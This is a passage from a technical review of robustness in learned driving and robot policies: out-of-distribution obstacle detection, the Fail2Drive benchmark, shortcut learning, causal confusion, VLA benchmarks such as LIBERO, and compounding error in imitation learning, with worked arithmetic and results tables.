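The energy is about −12.07 for the real car and −4.07 for the sofa. Higher energy means less familiar, so a threshold anywhere between the two values would separate them. However, I chose low scores for the sofa, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on three collections of road video, and energy did worse than maximum softmax on all three. On one of them, Lost and Found, energy had an FPR95 of 78.7%, compared with 56.1% for maximum softmax. A method with an extra class for unknown things had an FPR95 of 99.99%.

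Outlier exposure tries to create the missing guarantee through training. Developers cut objects out of another photo collection, such as COCO, paste them into ordinary street scenes and train the network to be unsure about them. One version of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pasted}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big]$$

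The first term rewards the right label $y$ on known pixels. The second is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so with three classes it pushes the predicted probabilities for a pasted sofa towards 33% each. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The PEBAL method instead trains the network to give pasted objects high energy, and adds an option to abstain.

In Yan and Elger's comparison, outlier exposure lowered the FPR95 of one detector, RbA, from 11.8% to 6.9% on RoadAnomaly. But a pasted object often differs from the street around it in texture and lighting, and a network can learn to detect that difference instead of the object. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that this leaves detectors poor at noticing familiar things in the wrong place. A traffic cone in the lane is a hazard, but it looks the same as a harmless one at the roadside. To address this, they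 moved objects already present in Cityscapes scenes onto the road and trained on more than 6,000 of the resulting images.

Mask-based methods, which include RbA, change what the network predicts. Instead of classifying each pixel separately, the network proposes perhaps 100 regions. Each region $i$ comes with a probability $c_{i,k}$ for each class and a mask $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 that gives how strongly the region covers pixel $x$. A common unfamiliarity score is

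$$S(x)=1-\max_k\sum_i c_{i,k}\,m_i(x)$$

On clear road, one region might cover a pixel with strength 0.99 and have a 98% probability of being road, so $S$ is about 0.03. On the sofa, the road region might cover a pixel with strength 0.10, and a doubtful car region (60% car) might cover it with strength 0.20. The sums are 0.098 for road and 0.12 for car, so $S$ is 0.88. Unlike softmax probabilities, these sums don't have to add up to 1, so a pixel can have a low sum for every class. Because the sums are built from whole regions, the flagged pixels also tend to form connected shapes, whereas pixel-by-pixel methods often flag scattered specks.

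Yan and Elger add a check that can detect an object without recognising it. They find the region that the network labels as road, fill in its outline, and look for holes, where something is probably standing. CLIP then compares each hole with descriptions of the 19 known classes, and the software raises an alarm unless one of them fits well. On 100 images from Lost and Found, adding this check to their starting method raised AP from 17.2% to 67.4%. On RoadAnomaly, where the objects are larger, AP rose by only two points.

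### Good scores on small test sets

Detectors have improved greatly on the standard tests. One of these tests, SegmentMeIfYouCan, has a track for varied anomalies and another for small obstacles, and its organisers withhold the test labels. The figures below come from Mu and colleagues, whose own detector is LARAD. UNO is another mask-based method, and PixOOD uses features from a large pretrained image network. Each cell gives AP and then FPR95, in percent.

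| Method | RoadAnomaly (60 images) | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies (100 images) | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles (327 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 45.1 / 44.6 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| RbA | 85.4 / 6.9 | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| UNO | 88.5 / 7.4 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| PixOOD | 96.4 / 4.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| LARAD | 94.1 / 4.0 | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.1 |

A RoadAnomaly image has about 920,000 pixels. Even at an FPR95 of 4%, nearly 37,000 of them could be wrongly flagged as anomalous, enough to form a false obstacle about 190 pixels square.

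The sets are also tiny. Sixty images contain some 55 million pixels, but neighbouring pixels belong to the same few objects, so the number of independent cases is closer to 60. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave a margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 test cases, gives about 18 points for 60. This margin applies to a simple rate, such as the share of images in which a detector finds the object. AP is not a simple rate, but having so few images must make it less certain too. Differences of two or three points between the best methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

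RoadAnomaly and the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan both contain unexpected objects on roads, but PixOOD has the highest AP in the table on the first and a very poor FPR95 on the second. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) also lists results on ADE-OoD, which draws on general photo collections. RbA's FPR95 there is 82.4%. Reported results also differ for the same method on the same images. Nayal and colleagues give RbA an AP of 90.3% on RoadAnomaly, about five points higher than in the table.

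Video should help a car detect unknown objects, because a real obstacle remains in view from one frame to the next. Rai and colleagues adapted SAM 2, a large video segmentation model, to flag such objects and compared it with methods that process each frame separately. On Lost and Found, its FPR95 was 6.2%, against 22.8% for the best single-frame method. They also built a much larger test from Chinese driving footage, with 12,480 frames in 12 sequences and obstacles that include traffic cones and dustbins. On this test, the video model's FPR95 was 3.9%, against 64.6% for the better of two single-frame methods.

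Yet on that same large test, the video model's AP was only 2.1%. Obstacles make up about 0.02% of the pixels, so even with a small false positive rate, false detections can far outnumber correct ones. The detections also flickered. Rai and colleagues measured how much of an obstacle a method flags in every frame of a sequence, combined with the same measure for the background, and the video model scored about 8 out of 100. Such gaps can affect a planner more than average accuracy does, as the earlier arithmetic on missed frames showed.

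On another data set, increasing the video model's input from two frames to eight lowered its AP from 65.3% to 16.9%. Rai and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate, about three per second, made successive frames too different to link. After training on German streets, all the methods raised many false alarms on footage from India, and even more at night. An unfamiliarity score can rise because of an unknown object or an unfamiliar street, and the planner can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

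### About one real alarm in 1,050

False alarms would be a nuisance even for a far better detector, because unknown objects are so rare. Imagine one that gives a single verdict per frame. It raises an alarm on 95% of the frames that contain an unknown object and on 1% of those that don't, and one frame in 100,000 contains such an object. (These numbers are illustrative.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

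$$P(\text{unknown}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.00001}{0.95\times 0.00001+0.01\times 0.99999}\approx 0.00095$$

The detector raises a false alarm on one frame in 100, or six a minute at 10 frames a second, and about one alarm in 1,050 is real. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one frame in 105,000.

Waiting for three alarms in a row helps much less when false alarms come in runs, as they tend to do, just as missed detections do. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. The detector would still catch $0.95^3$, or 86%, of the real cases, and about nine alarms in ten would be real. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, three in a row occur with probability $0.01\times0.9\times0.9$, or 0.81%, and only about one alarm in 950 is real.

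*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) shows the same effect in measured data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Of 193.9 million measured points, 87,499 were anomalous, meaning they belonged to unexpected objects. The paper's detector gave a random anomalous point a higher score than a random normal one about 97% of the time. But to find 95% of the anomalous points, it also had to flag 20.55 million normal ones, so only about one flagged point in 250 was anomalous. The method it built on did much worse, flagging 67.54 million normal points.

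### Slowing down, stopping or asking a person

Whether a car should act on such a weak alarm depends on how much harm the action would cause if the alarm were false. If $p$ is the probability that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when $p$ times the harm it would prevent exceeds $1-p$ times the harm it would cause. With one real alarm in 1,050, the harm prevented must be over a thousand times the harm caused. A crash is easily that much worse than briefly easing off the accelerator, but it may not be that much worse than an emergency stop with a lorry close behind.

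Slowing down is the least disruptive response, and it greatly shortens the stopping distance. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 19 m to stop from 15 m/s but only 8 m from 10 m/s. Still, a car that slowed down six times a minute would hardly ever reach its normal speed, and drivers behind it would have to react each time.

Stopping gives the software time to collect more views of the object, and it makes sense when the object blocks the lane. But a car that stops in moving traffic becomes an unexpected obstacle for other drivers. The car also needs a way to decide when to move again, because the software will still not recognize the object a minute later.

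A person at a remote desk could recognise the sofa at once, but response time and staffing limit this approach. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 m before the answer arrives, so it has to slow down or stop anyway. If a single car raises six false alarms a minute and each takes ten seconds to handle, it occupies one person full-time. Human help is therefore affordable only after other checks have removed nearly all the false alarms.

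Location helps a planner decide whether to respond to an object it cannot identify. An object in the car's path requires some action whatever it is, while one on the pavement usually requires none. The planner can therefore do without the object's name if its input shows that the space is occupied. It is harder to determine whether learned driving policies use that information.

### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this directly in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its closed-loop benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, with an average route length of 219 m. One route in each pair contains an ordinary CARLA situation that appears in training, or in some cases just an open road. The other has the same road, starting point and traffic but adds one of 17 types of new situation, such as animals crossing, oddly parked cars or completely blocked roads.

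The researchers ran seven learned policies three times each. The success rate is the share of routes that a policy finishes without an infraction.

| Policy | Main input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
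| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The average relative drop is 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. A hand-written policy with access to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle these situations, so it isn't a fair comparison, but its success shows that the routes are solvable.

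PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though the simulator gives it the true positions of objects, so better recognition alone would not have prevented the drop. Pretraining on images and text did not reliably prevent large drops either. Orion and SimLingo are both vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on models trained on images and text. Orion had the smallest drop, but from a low starting point, and SimLingo had nearly the largest.

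The effect on performance depended heavily on the kind of novelty. For the four strongest policies, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which deducts points for infractions, into a single score out of 100. This score fell by only 7.2% on average when the car had to brake for something with an unfamiliar appearance. The results for animals help explain the small drop. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, which output labelled boxes, were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human. HiP-AD mislabelled such animals as pedestrians, which made the car brake. Pigs and crocodiles often got no useful label. A model forced to choose among known classes can therefore act correctly if the nearest class calls for the same response.

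When the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, the score fell by 33.6%. Against obstacles assembled from unusual objects, no policy scored above 23. TransFuser++ sometimes drove into obstacles that were plainly visible in its LiDAR data, because it had not drawn bounding boxes around them.

The largest drop, 53.6%, came in situations that required an unfamiliar action. Obstacles in the training data always left room to pass, so the policies had never needed to stop and wait at a completely blocked road. In one test, a wall printed with a picture of a road with traffic blocked the way, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. All four policies scored zero on the wall routes, including one where the wall had only a brick pattern. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or a cyclist ahead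 that wasn't there.

The 53.6% figure needs careful interpretation. The paired route for a blocked road is the same road with nothing on it, so the comparison reflects the difficulty of the blockage as well as its novelty. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal isolates novelty much better. There are also only about six pairs per type of situation, and CARLA is not very realistic, as Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge. The failures are still hard to excuse, since stopping for a wall is not a difficult manoeuvre.

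The benchmark also tested for overreaction, using scenes where the right response was to drive on normally. Most policies kept high scores in these scenes, but PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed without leaving its lane.

Newer systems have raised the scores. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the driving policy unchanged and add separate skills for tasks such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. They report higher success rates on Fail2Drive, but they used Fail2Drive to revise the last version of their system. The benchmark's situations were no longer new to that version, so its result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar object.

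The roadworks tests showed most clearly what the original policies had learned. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard roadworks, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in the lane. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

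## Models that pass a test without using the relevant part of the scene

PlanT 2.0's perfect score on Fail2Drive's standard roadworks did not reveal that it depended on the traffic cones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of relying on shortcuts like this. They add that researchers in comparative psychology, education and linguistics know of related problems.

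### Two cues that agree

Let $c$ be the cue that the task is about, such as an obstruction in the lane, and let $s$ be a shortcut, such as the cones. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the two agree in every example drawn from $P$, then a rule $f$ gives the same outputs whichever cue it uses, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(c),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(s),Y)]$$

Rules based on either cue have the same training loss, so nothing in the data favours the right one. They also score the same on any test set drawn from the same $P$, however large. Their outputs differ only where $s\neq c$, for example where someone has taken the cones away.

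In real data, the shortcut and the right cue seldom agree perfectly. If they agree in 99% of examples, a network that relies entirely on the shortcut loses one percentage point of accuracy, and only those rare examples where they disagree push training towards the right cue. Networks also tend to learn easier features once these are enough to classify the training examples correctly, according to the summary of research in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022). Bright orange cones are probably easier to learn than the general idea of a blocked lane.

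### Planning on nuScenes without a camera

The nuScenes data set contains about 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. For years it was a standard open-loop test of planning, and the main score was the planned path's average distance from the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small three-layer network that received no camera or LiDAR data and that they call an "impractical toy". Its input was 21 numbers: 12 for the car's last four positions and headings, six for its velocity and acceleration, and three for a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m. Two leading camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, had average errors of 0.37 m and 1.03 m.

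Two of these inputs are somewhat suspect because they come from the recording of the human's drive. A self-driving car would have to use its own past positions, not the human's. The command is "turn left" if the human moved more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds, so it contains a little of the answer. But adding the command only lowered the error from 0.35 m to 0.29 m, so it doesn't explain most of the result.

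Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, dropped the past positions and kept the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle (the direction it faces) and command. They compared this network, Ego-MLP, with camera-based planners tested with and without data on the car's own motion. They also introduced a measure of the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road.

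| Planner | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

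Driving straight on at the current speed beats both camera-only planners on distance, largely because the car is going straight in 73.9% of the data. In much of the rest, the car's motion already reflects what the driver has seen. For example, if a driver approaching a red light at 10 m/s is braking at 2 m/s², the car will cover 21 m in the next three seconds, and a planner can calculate this from speed and acceleration without seeing the light. The planner needs the camera just before the driver starts to brake, when the same calculation gives 30 m. That is badly wrong, but such moments make up a small part of a recording. If Ego-MLP were controlling a real car, it would have no way to detect the red light.

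The scores don't show whether VAD had taken the shortcut, because it could have reached similar answers using its cameras. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing all its camera images with blank ones. Its perception failed completely, but its planning scores hardly changed. When they instead set its speed input to 100 m/s, it planned extremely impractical paths.

The cameras did contribute something, since UniAD hit the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP, but this advantage barely shows in the usual measures. Those measures are also coarse. Zhai and colleagues found that the standard collision check, which divides the road into half-metre squares, counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although nobody had crashed. Their network scored 0.19% on this check and VAD scored 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Later planning benchmarks such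 as NAVSIM are designed to reduce these weaknesses.

### Copying the brake light

Speed and acceleration help on nuScenes because they result from decisions the driver has already made. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) studies the general problem. The classic example is a policy that learns when to brake from images showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

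Let $H_t$ be the hazard at time $t$, such as a pedestrian in the road, let $A_t$ be the driver's action, and let $B_t$ be the indicator. The causal graph is

$$H_{t-1}\rightarrow A_{t-1}\rightarrow B_t,\qquad H_{t-1}\rightarrow H_t\rightarrow A_t$$

The indicator $B_t$ and the driver's action $A_t$ are strongly correlated because a hazard usually lasts for many frames and causes both. There is no arrow from $B_t$ to $A_t$, since drivers don't brake in response to the indicator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) therefore models the hazard as a confounder, or common cause.

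The shortcut can score extremely well. Suppose a driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds, and the indicator lags the brake by one frame. At 10 frames a second, the rule "brake if the indicator is on" is wrong on only two of the 600 frames, the one where braking should start and the one where it should stop, so its accuracy is 99.7%. Once the policy is driving, however, the indicator comes on only after the policy has braked, and the policy brakes only if the indicator is on, so it never brakes.

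Covering the dashboard wouldn't remove the problem, because a policy that receives its own past actions can repeat the last one, and a policy that receives several past frames can often work out the last action from them. Extra information can therefore make an imitation policy worse even while lowering its error on recordings.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy in two steps. They divide the state into variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and describe each possible causal graph by a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, in which a 1 means that the variable influences the expert's action. They then train one network for all the graphs at once:

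$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,A)}\big[\ell\big(f_\phi(X\odot G,\;G),\,A\big)\big]$$

$X\odot G$ sets the variables marked 0 in $G$ to zero, and training picks $G$ at random. With two variables, the road and the indicator, the network learns four policies: one that uses both, one that uses neither, one that uses only the road, and one that uses only the indicator.

The recordings aren't enough to determine which of these is right, so the researchers intervene by letting the policy act under different choices of $G$ and looking for the one that does best. The policy that uses only the indicator scores 99.7% on the recording but fails at the first pedestrian. There are $2^n$ possible graphs for $n$ variables, over a million for 20 variables, so the method uses a targeted search instead of trying them all.

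This method requires letting bad policies act, which for cars means using a simulator. It also requires variables that separate the cues. With camera images, the variables are features that a network has learned, and a single feature may mix the indicator with the road. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) nevertheless applies the idea to a robot arm's image features, choosing the list $G$ that gives the highest reward over whole attempts at the task.

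### A coin that was always at the end

Agents that learn by acting can also take shortcuts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle is fatal.

If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, the agent gets the coin on every run in which it reaches the end, and on no others. Closed-loop testing on thousands of new levels can't distinguish the two outcomes if the coin is at the end of those levels too.

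*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested with the coin in random places that it could reach. The agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The paper distinguishes this pursuit of the wrong goal from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

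The agent picks up some coins that happen to lie in its path, which can make the failure look milder than it is. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

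A little variety in training was enough to separate the cues. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became less common as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins increased. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. But the researchers knew which cue to vary, and developers of a driving policy usually don't know which shortcuts it has learned.

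### Robot arms on LIBERO

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Developers of VLAs usually report results on 40 tasks in four groups (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and scores above 95% are now common. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal are identical, and the objects' starting positions differ only by amounts a person can hardly see, so a policy can do well by replaying a memorised movement.

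LIBERO-PRO changes the tasks by altering the colour, texture or size of objects, moving objects, rewording the instruction, asking for a different task, or changing the background and lighting. Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The researchers report that all three succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks, but their success rates fell sharply when objects were moved or the task changed. In the Goal group, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time with moved objects, and the other two never did. In a separate test of how far an object could move, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, while that of π0.5 stayed above zero until about 0.4.

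The arm's behavior is more informative than the scores. When told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, it reached for a tin of alphabet soup that had been put in the bottle's place. If the spot was empty, it closed its gripper on air. When an object had been moved a short distance, the arm tended to go to the old position.

A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), varies seven things: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Several research groups have tested newer models on it. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its own model and for OpenVLA-OFT and ABot-M0. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results on all 10,030 variants for a version of ABot-M0 built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, a type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will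 change.

| Model | LIBERO | Moved camera | New starting pose | Reworded instruction | LIBERO-Plus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6% | 60.4% | 67.9% | 86.4% | 81.6% |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.1% | 59.8% | 48.2% | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 87.8% |

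(The overall figures weight the seven categories slightly differently from one source to another. Training on perturbed scenes as well generally raises them.)

All five models score within two points of each other on LIBERO, but their success from a new starting pose ranges from 32% to 96%. The standard score can also rank models in the wrong order. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world-action model FastWAM scored higher than ImageWAM on LIBERO, 97.0% to 92.9%, but lower on a shared sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, 55.3% to 65.3%. These results don't show the linear relationship found between scores on the old and new ImageNet test sets.

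Every model in the table has trouble when the camera is moved. This is plausibly because the camera never moves in the training data, so a given position in the image always corresponds to the same position on the tabletop. A policy can learn to reach based on image position alone, and it then reaches for the wrong place once the camera moves. The weakness may be worse than these results suggest, because many robots also have a wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus does not change. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera in its experiments because a policy could pass the test by relying on that view.

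### When the picture implies the instruction

A VLA should need its instruction to decide what to do. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, explain why it often doesn't, using conditional entropy. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$H(\ell\mid v)=-\sum_{v,\ell}P(v,\ell)\log_2 P(\ell\mid v)$$

measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who has seen the image. If two instructions are equally likely for a given image, it is 1 bit. If one of them accompanies the image 99% of the time, it is only 0.08 bits, and if each scene has a single instruction, it is zero.

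The most that the instruction can improve the prediction of the action is the conditional mutual information between the two, which can't exceed this uncertainty:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

When a policy predicts an action $a$ from an image $v$ and an instruction $\ell$, the lowest loss it can reach is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$. Without the instruction, the lowest loss is $H(a\mid v)$. If $H(\ell\mid v)\le\varepsilon$, the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, a policy that ignores the instruction can still reach nearly the lowest training loss. Xu and colleagues argue that robot data usually fit this case, because each recording contains many images but only one instruction, and recordings with different instructions seldom contain similar images.

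The inequality shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with little loss, but not that it will. It suggests a test using LIBERO's Goal group, where ten instructions apply to the same starting scene. The first image therefore leaves $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about which one was given. Policies should depend on the instruction far more in this group than in the others.

An experiment in *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison. It replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence and still counted success at the original task. The four policies were two VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA). Each cell gives the success rate with the right instruction, then with the unrelated sentence.

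| Task group | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% / 66.4% | 97.7% / 53.2% | 98.2% / 37.4% | 98.5% / 75.2% |
| Object | 98.2% / 64.9% | 98.5% / 52.8% | 100% / 87.0% | 99.6% / 49.2% |
| Long | 92.4% / 78.6% | 94.4% / 59.6% | 95.2% / 47.6% | 98.5% / 79.8% |
| Goal | 98.0% / 11.7% | 97.5% / 4.0% | 97.0% / 4.8% | 97.2% / 12.0% |

In the Goal group, success falls to roughly the level of guessing one task out of ten. In the other groups, the policies often complete a task they were not asked to do, presumably because the scene alone identifies it. This pattern fits the entropy account well.

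The words in an instruction do have some effect. An unrelated sentence lowered success in every cell of the table, although Zhou and colleagues report that a policy given a string such as "xxx" moved almost exactly as before. Changing only the nouns did less harm, and π0.5 scored 99.0% on Spatial tasks with random nouns. On a fruit-selection task, Lee and colleagues found that a random string cut π0.5's success from 64% to 34%. A policy can also be insensitive to words without being skilled, as Mimic-Video's success on the same task went from 8% to 10%.

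In their most direct test, Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and GR00T 94.2%. A simple linear classifier could still identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activity of both these VLAs, so the information was present but had little influence on which object the arm approached. The reason remains unclear, because the measurements of attention inside the networks don't establish a cause.

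One proposed remedy, from Xu and colleagues, is to train a policy on images and actions alone, then freeze it and add the instruction, so that the main way left to lower the loss is to use the words. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5.

### Failures that need no shortcut

Some of these failures may occur because the policy has not learned the required movement, rather than because it ignores the scene. If an object moves 30 cm, the arm needs a movement that no demonstration contained, and a policy that has located the object correctly may still fail to pick it up. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes its own model's failures on new layouts to this limitation and predicts that larger, more varied data sets will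 reduce it. In *APT*, the policy mostly followed the instruction correctly on Goal tasks with moved objects but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles, and a success rate does not distinguish these failures from others.

The objection applies especially to LIBERO-PRO, where replaying a training movement fails by design whenever objects move or the task changes. *RoboSeed* also cautions that LIBERO-Plus's categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score for camera changes than for lighting doesn't show what caused the failures. Even the gripper closing on empty air is ambiguous evidence, because demonstrations of successful grasps contain no examples of an arm not grasping. The driving policies that met a completely blocked road had the same gap in their training.

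This objection is weaker for the starting pose. ΔWAM reached 96.2% there after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, so a policy trained on them can handle the change, and they are unlikely to be the only cause of Dynin-Robotics' 48.2%. The objection is weakest for the experiment that changed the requested object. The training data included each of the simulated objects, and Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the arm tried to reach as well as whether it succeeded. An arm that lacked only the right movement would move toward the requested object and fail to pick it up, but these arms usually went to the original one and picked it up.

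## How a model's own errors lead it into unfamiliar states

A policy that uses the right cues and has learned the right movements can still fail within a minute of driving, because its small mistakes lead it into states that the expert's recordings hardly cover. Researchers call the resulting growth in mistakes compounding error.

### One error in a thousand

Suppose a policy $\pi$ has learned from recordings of an expert $\pi^*$. The policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits. A run has $T$ steps, and each step has a loss of at most 1, for example 1 whenever a car is out of its lane.

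If errors had no effect on later states, as when a network labels unrelated photographs, the expected number of errors would be $T\varepsilon$. For a policy that acts, let $\varepsilon_t$ be its error probability at step $t$ on the expert's states, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, and the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the error rate on the recordings gives no information about how the policy behaves. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With $J$ for the expected total cost of a run,

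$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a model's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, $T$, because a first mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps that follow.

At 10 decisions a second, a minute of driving has $T=600$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the model would get an average of 0.6 steps wrong if its errors didn't affect later steps, but the bound allows an average as high as 360.

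The 360 is a worst case. A policy would reach it only if it went wrong at the very first step in 60% of runs and never recovered. If the chance of a first mistake is 0.001 at every step, 55% of the runs contain no mistake at all, and the expected cost is about 149 steps even if the policy never recovers. Still, the quadratic growth is real in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which the expected number of mistakes is

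$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

This formula applies to a program that has to repeat a digit, 0 or 1, by copying its own previous output. One copying error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. With the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, the program produces about 126 wrong outputs.

A policy that can recover from its errors spends much less time off course. If it has a fixed 1% chance of getting back on course at each step after an error, the expected number of steps off course falls from 149 to about 46. If the chance is 10%, the number falls to about 6.

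A policy's ability to recover from an error depends on whether its training included examples of recovery. Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitating program often ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because none of the planner's runs showed how to get free. More runs by the planner did not help, because they contained the same early jumps.

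### When longer tasks do no extra harm

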